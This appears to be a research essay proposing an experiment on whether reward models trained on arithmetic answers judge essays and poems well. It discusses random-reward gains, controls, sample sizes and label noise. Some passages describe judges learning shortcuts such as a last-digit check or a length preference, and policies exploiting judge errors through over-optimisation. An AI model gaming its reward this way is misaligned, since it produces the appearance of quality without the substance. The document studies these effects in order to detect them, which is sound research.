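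The two responses in a format pair might both give the answer 1,702, one on a final line as the prompt asked and the other within a sentence. There is some reason to expect trouble with such pairs. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), one of several studies of reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards, performance improved on the same questions in one benchmark whether training rewarded correct, incorrect or random answers. Learning the answer format could explain this.

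The human version shows what the same model can learn from direct evidence about what people like. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models under changing preferences, likewise trains a "ceiling" model on the true labels and uses it only for evaluation.

### Why coin tosses can raise a score

The shuffled version is needed because random rewards can improve a model even though they contain no information about which answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards of 1 or 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8.

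These experiments trained policies. A generative judge trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy, one whose output is a verdict, so the same thing could happen to it.

One explanation is that training makes the model use an already successful method more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, without running it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

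The increase in code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, a gain of 8.2 points. Even if the model had always written code, the gain would have been 11.5 points, about half the measured increase. The model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

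It is also unclear why random rewards would favour the habit. Shao and colleagues suggest a cause in the training algorithm, GRPO, which limits how far one update should raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, while a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, so the limit may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that this bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models too.

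Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of contaminated benchmarks, repeats the experiment and finds that random rewards help Qwen but not Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Gupta and Joshi review the dispute and regard it as unresolved.

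Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems for *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so memorised test questions can't explain their results. They trained OLMo-2, an openly documented model, from many points in its development. From one of them, random rewards raised its average accuracy by 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

A further test replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run passed 23%. The training contained no arithmetic to learn from, so the successful runs presumably made the model better at using what it had already learned. The shuffled version of the judge is meant to detect this kind of improvement.

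The 26.8-point gain came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. If half of all runs behave like this, a single shuffled run would not show the effect half the time, and none of three runs would show it one time in eight. The proposed experiment therefore needs about eight runs of each trained version. It also needs at least two families of base model, because Shao and colleagues found that rewards that work on Qwen often fail on Llama and OLMo.

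Random rewards have done much less for open-ended text. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on open-ended benchmarks only from 11.6 to 12.6, while a reward model raised it to 37.3. Training with the shuffled judge may well leave essays at the base model's level. But the gain from arithmetic would probably be small too, and without this control we couldn't tell what caused it.

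### Test pairs from products to poems

The test pairs are ordered by how much of the judgement a rule can settle, from all of it to almost none. The first pairs are new arithmetic problems, with larger numbers than the training pairs and wrong answers produced in a different way. A judge that had learned the last-digit check should fail here. Word problems come next, followed by proofs in ordinary prose, factual explanations, essays and finally poems.

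People label the proofs and every task after them, with specialists labelling the proofs and explanations. The prompts and responses should be new, so that no version of the reward model has been trained on them. The responses should come from several language models and some human writers, because a reward model can otherwise do well by recognising one writer's style.

Proofs, explanations and essays each need two sets of pairs. In the natural set, the responses can differ in any way, including in their errors. In the matched set, checkers have found no errors in either response. Both sets are balanced for length, with people preferring the longer response in exactly half of the pairs, so a judge that always picks the longer one scores 50%. Researchers could balance the probability that the base model gives each response in the same way, since Clymer and colleagues found that reward models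 often prefer familiar-sounding text. Poems need only one set, balanced in the same way.

The matched sets matter because arithmetic training could plausibly make a reward model better at detecting errors without affecting its judgement of writing quality. Results on natural pairs alone would not distinguish better error detection from better judgement of quality.

### The share of the gain recovered

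For each kind of text, the main result is how much of the human version's improvement the arithmetic version achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{arithmetic-trained accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{human-trained accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

Suppose the base judge agrees with people on 68% of essay pairs, the arithmetic version on 71% and the human version on 78%. Recovery is then (71 − 68)/(78 − 68), or 0.3. Clymer and colleagues divide the same 3-point gain by the accuracy of direct training (78) rather than by its gain (10), which would give 3/78, or about 0.04.

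The formula adapts "performance gap recovered", which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced to measure how well strong models learn from weaker models' labels. In its reward modelling tests, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The paper measures the gap from the weak model's accuracy, not the untrained strong model's, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with results from this formula. Still, a score of 0.3 from training on arithmetic alone would be surprisingly good.

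Ratios like this become unstable when the denominator is small. If the human version reached only 70%, the same three-point gain would give a recovery of 1.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a worse case, where the weak model scored 0.894 and the supposed ceiling 0.891, so the ratio was meaningless. The researchers should therefore publish all the accuracies and calculate recovery only where the human version clearly beats the base.

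Recovery also combines the effect of the labels with the effect of training itself. If the shuffled version reaches 70% on the essays, two of the three points came without any information about which product was right. Only the remaining point, a recovery of 0.1, comes from the arithmetic labels. Shuffled training could also damage the judge and make the arithmetic version look good by comparison, so the arithmetic version has to beat both the shuffled version and the base.

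### How many pairs the test needs

A judge that is right 55% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that guesses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780 \text{ pairs}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection (the test's power).

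Beating chance would not show transfer, however, if the base judge already beats it. The more important comparison is between the arithmetic version and the base on the same pairs, and only the pairs where they choose differently affect it. Suppose they differ on 20% of pairs, with the arithmetic version right on 11.5% and the base right on 8.5%. The gain is three points, and detecting it takes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.20 - 0.03^2}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}740 \text{ pairs}$$

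At ten minutes a pair, reading the essays would take 290 hours. Testing the two judges on separate sets would take much longer, because each judge would need about 3,700 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general sample-size formula for paired comparisons like this. The matching significance test is McNemar's, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results.

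The estimate of recovery would still be rough. With 1,740 pairs, a three-point gain has a margin of error of about 2.1 points either way, so recovery could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 even if the ten-point denominator were exact.

These figures are correct only if the pairs are independent, and several essay pairs written for one prompt are not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the calculated error is half the true error, the test needs four times as many pairs. Treating each prompt as the unit when calculating errors fixes this, but the simplest plan is to use one essay pair per prompt.

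The researchers should also name one main comparison in advance, and the sensible choice is arithmetic against base on the natural essay pairs. If they tested six kinds of text at the 5% level and no version had a real advantage, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 26%. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

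A result that isn't significant doesn't show that transfer is absent. To show that it is absent, the researchers need to decide in advance the largest gain they would ignore. Showing that two equally good judges are within three points of each other takes about 1,900 pairs, again assuming that the judges differ on 20% of the pairs.

### Letting the judge choose and teach

Accuracy on pairs may miss errors that appear only when a judge has many responses to choose from, so the next test is best-of-n selection. A fixed policy writes 64 essays for each prompt, and every version of the judge runs a knockout tournament to pick a winner from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare each winner with a fresh essay from the same policy, without knowing which is which.

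If everyone agreed on how to rank the essays, a perfect judge's pick from $n$ essays would beat the fresh essay with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for 4 essays, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64. A random pick would win 50% of the time at every $n$. A curve that rises at 16 and falls at 64 would mean that some of the judge's top picks scored well because of its errors, which is over-optimisation on a small scale.

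The hardest test trains a separate policy on each judge's verdicts. The prompts must ask for essays, because answers to arithmetic problems leave little room for better writing. Only the reward should differ between runs, as in an experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) that fixes the policy, data, settings and training budget. Another policy should be trained on purely random rewards as a control. The shuffled judge can't replace this control, because it may keep much of the base model's ability to judge essays and so give useful rewards.

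People should compare essays from several stages of training with essays from the starting policy, which will take hundreds of comparisons. When Raychev and colleagues used a second language model to check their creative-writing results, the policies trained with one kind of judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 63%. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 190 comparisons.

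Pairwise comparisons also miss repetition across outputs. In Raychev and colleagues' work, 94% of the stories sampled from one highly rated policy had the same opening line. A reader who sees only one of these stories may think the line is good, so someone also has to read many outputs side by side.

### What each pattern would mean

The experiment would show the kind of reward transfer that matters to developers if the arithmetic-trained reward model beats the base and both controls on matched essays and poems, and policies trained with it write essays that people prefer. Very little existing evidence suggests this will happen.

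A more plausible success is that the judge improves on natural explanations and essays but not on the matched pairs. This would mean the arithmetic labels had improved its ability to detect errors but not its ability to judge the quality of writing. Such a judge could still be valuable for medical or legal answers, and a developer could combine it with a smaller set of human preferences about style. It would help little with ranking poems or choosing between two competent essays.

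The gain might also extend only as far as word problems or proofs. That would show transfer between closed or nearly closed tasks, but it would not support any claim about open-ended text.

If the shuffled or format version gains as much as the arithmetic version, the training has helped for some reason other than the correct products. A developer might reasonably use the cheap training anyway, but the result would not show that a judge had learned something about quality from arithmetic.

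Two results would make the experiment uninformative. If the arithmetic model fails on new arithmetic problems, it has learned a shortcut, and its failure on essays is weak evidence about whether a model that had learned arithmetic would also fail on them. If the human-label model doesn't beat the base model, either the essay labels have no learnable pattern or the training method doesn't work, so the experiment can't show whether training on arithmetic transfers to essays.

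The judge's accuracy could also rise while the policies trained on it get worse. Developers could then use the judge to filter existing essays, but it would be unsuitable for training policies, which is the main use of a reward model.

### Unreliable labels and convenient excuses

Random disagreement among human labels is less of a problem for recovery than for accuracy, which partly answers the objection that human labels aren't the truth and so agreement with them proves nothing about quality. If, as before, each label matches the majority's choice 75% of the time, independently of the judge's errors, judges that pick the majority's choice 68%, 71% and 78% of the time would score 59%, 60.5% and 64%. The differences between the judges halve, so recovery is still 1.5/5, or 0.3.

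The experiment now has to detect a gain of 1.5 points, which takes about 7,000 pairs instead of 1,740. Collecting three labels for every pair would cut the number of pairs needed by nearly half but raise the total number of labels by about 60%, so most of the money should go on new pairs. A few hundred pairs with five or more labels each would be enough to estimate how much people disagree.

A bias that all the labellers share will not cancel out. If they all like a confident tone, for example, the human version will learn to reward it, and the arithmetic version will look worse because it has not. Using different people for the training and test labels would reduce this problem, though any bias common to both groups would remain. For factual explanations, the researchers can also plant errors and check whether each judge detects them. There is no equivalent check for poems, and the preferences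 of informed readers are probably the best standard available.

If transfer fails, the model may have been too small. Training the same model on human preferences partly tests this, because if it learns to predict people's choices, it is large enough to represent them. Small models can do this fairly well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with human preferences 65.3% of the time, and one with 8 billion parameters did so 70.6% of the time.

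But a model might be large enough to learn from human preferences and still too small to generalise from arithmetic. Running the experiment at three or four model sizes would help test this. If recovery rose with size, say from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.3, we could reasonably expect more recovery from a larger model. If it stayed near zero at every size, it would be much less likely that the models were simply too small.

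The arithmetic data could also be at fault, and the defender can always suggest another dataset. The researchers can limit this objection by testing a few obvious variations, such as corrupted answers versus a model's own mistakes, products alone versus worked solutions, and 1,000 pairs versus 100,000. A finite experiment can't show that every arithmetic dataset would fail, but it can show that the ones a developer would actually try do.

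Even if arithmetic pairs work, developers don't need them when human labels do the same job cheaply. To test this, the researchers could train more versions of the reward model on 100, 300 and 1,000 human preference pairs and find which one performs as well on essays as the arithmetic version. Arithmetic pairs could save a developer a lot of money if 100,000 of them work as well as 5,000 human ones, but if they only work as well as 100, the developer would do better to spend two days collecting human preferences.
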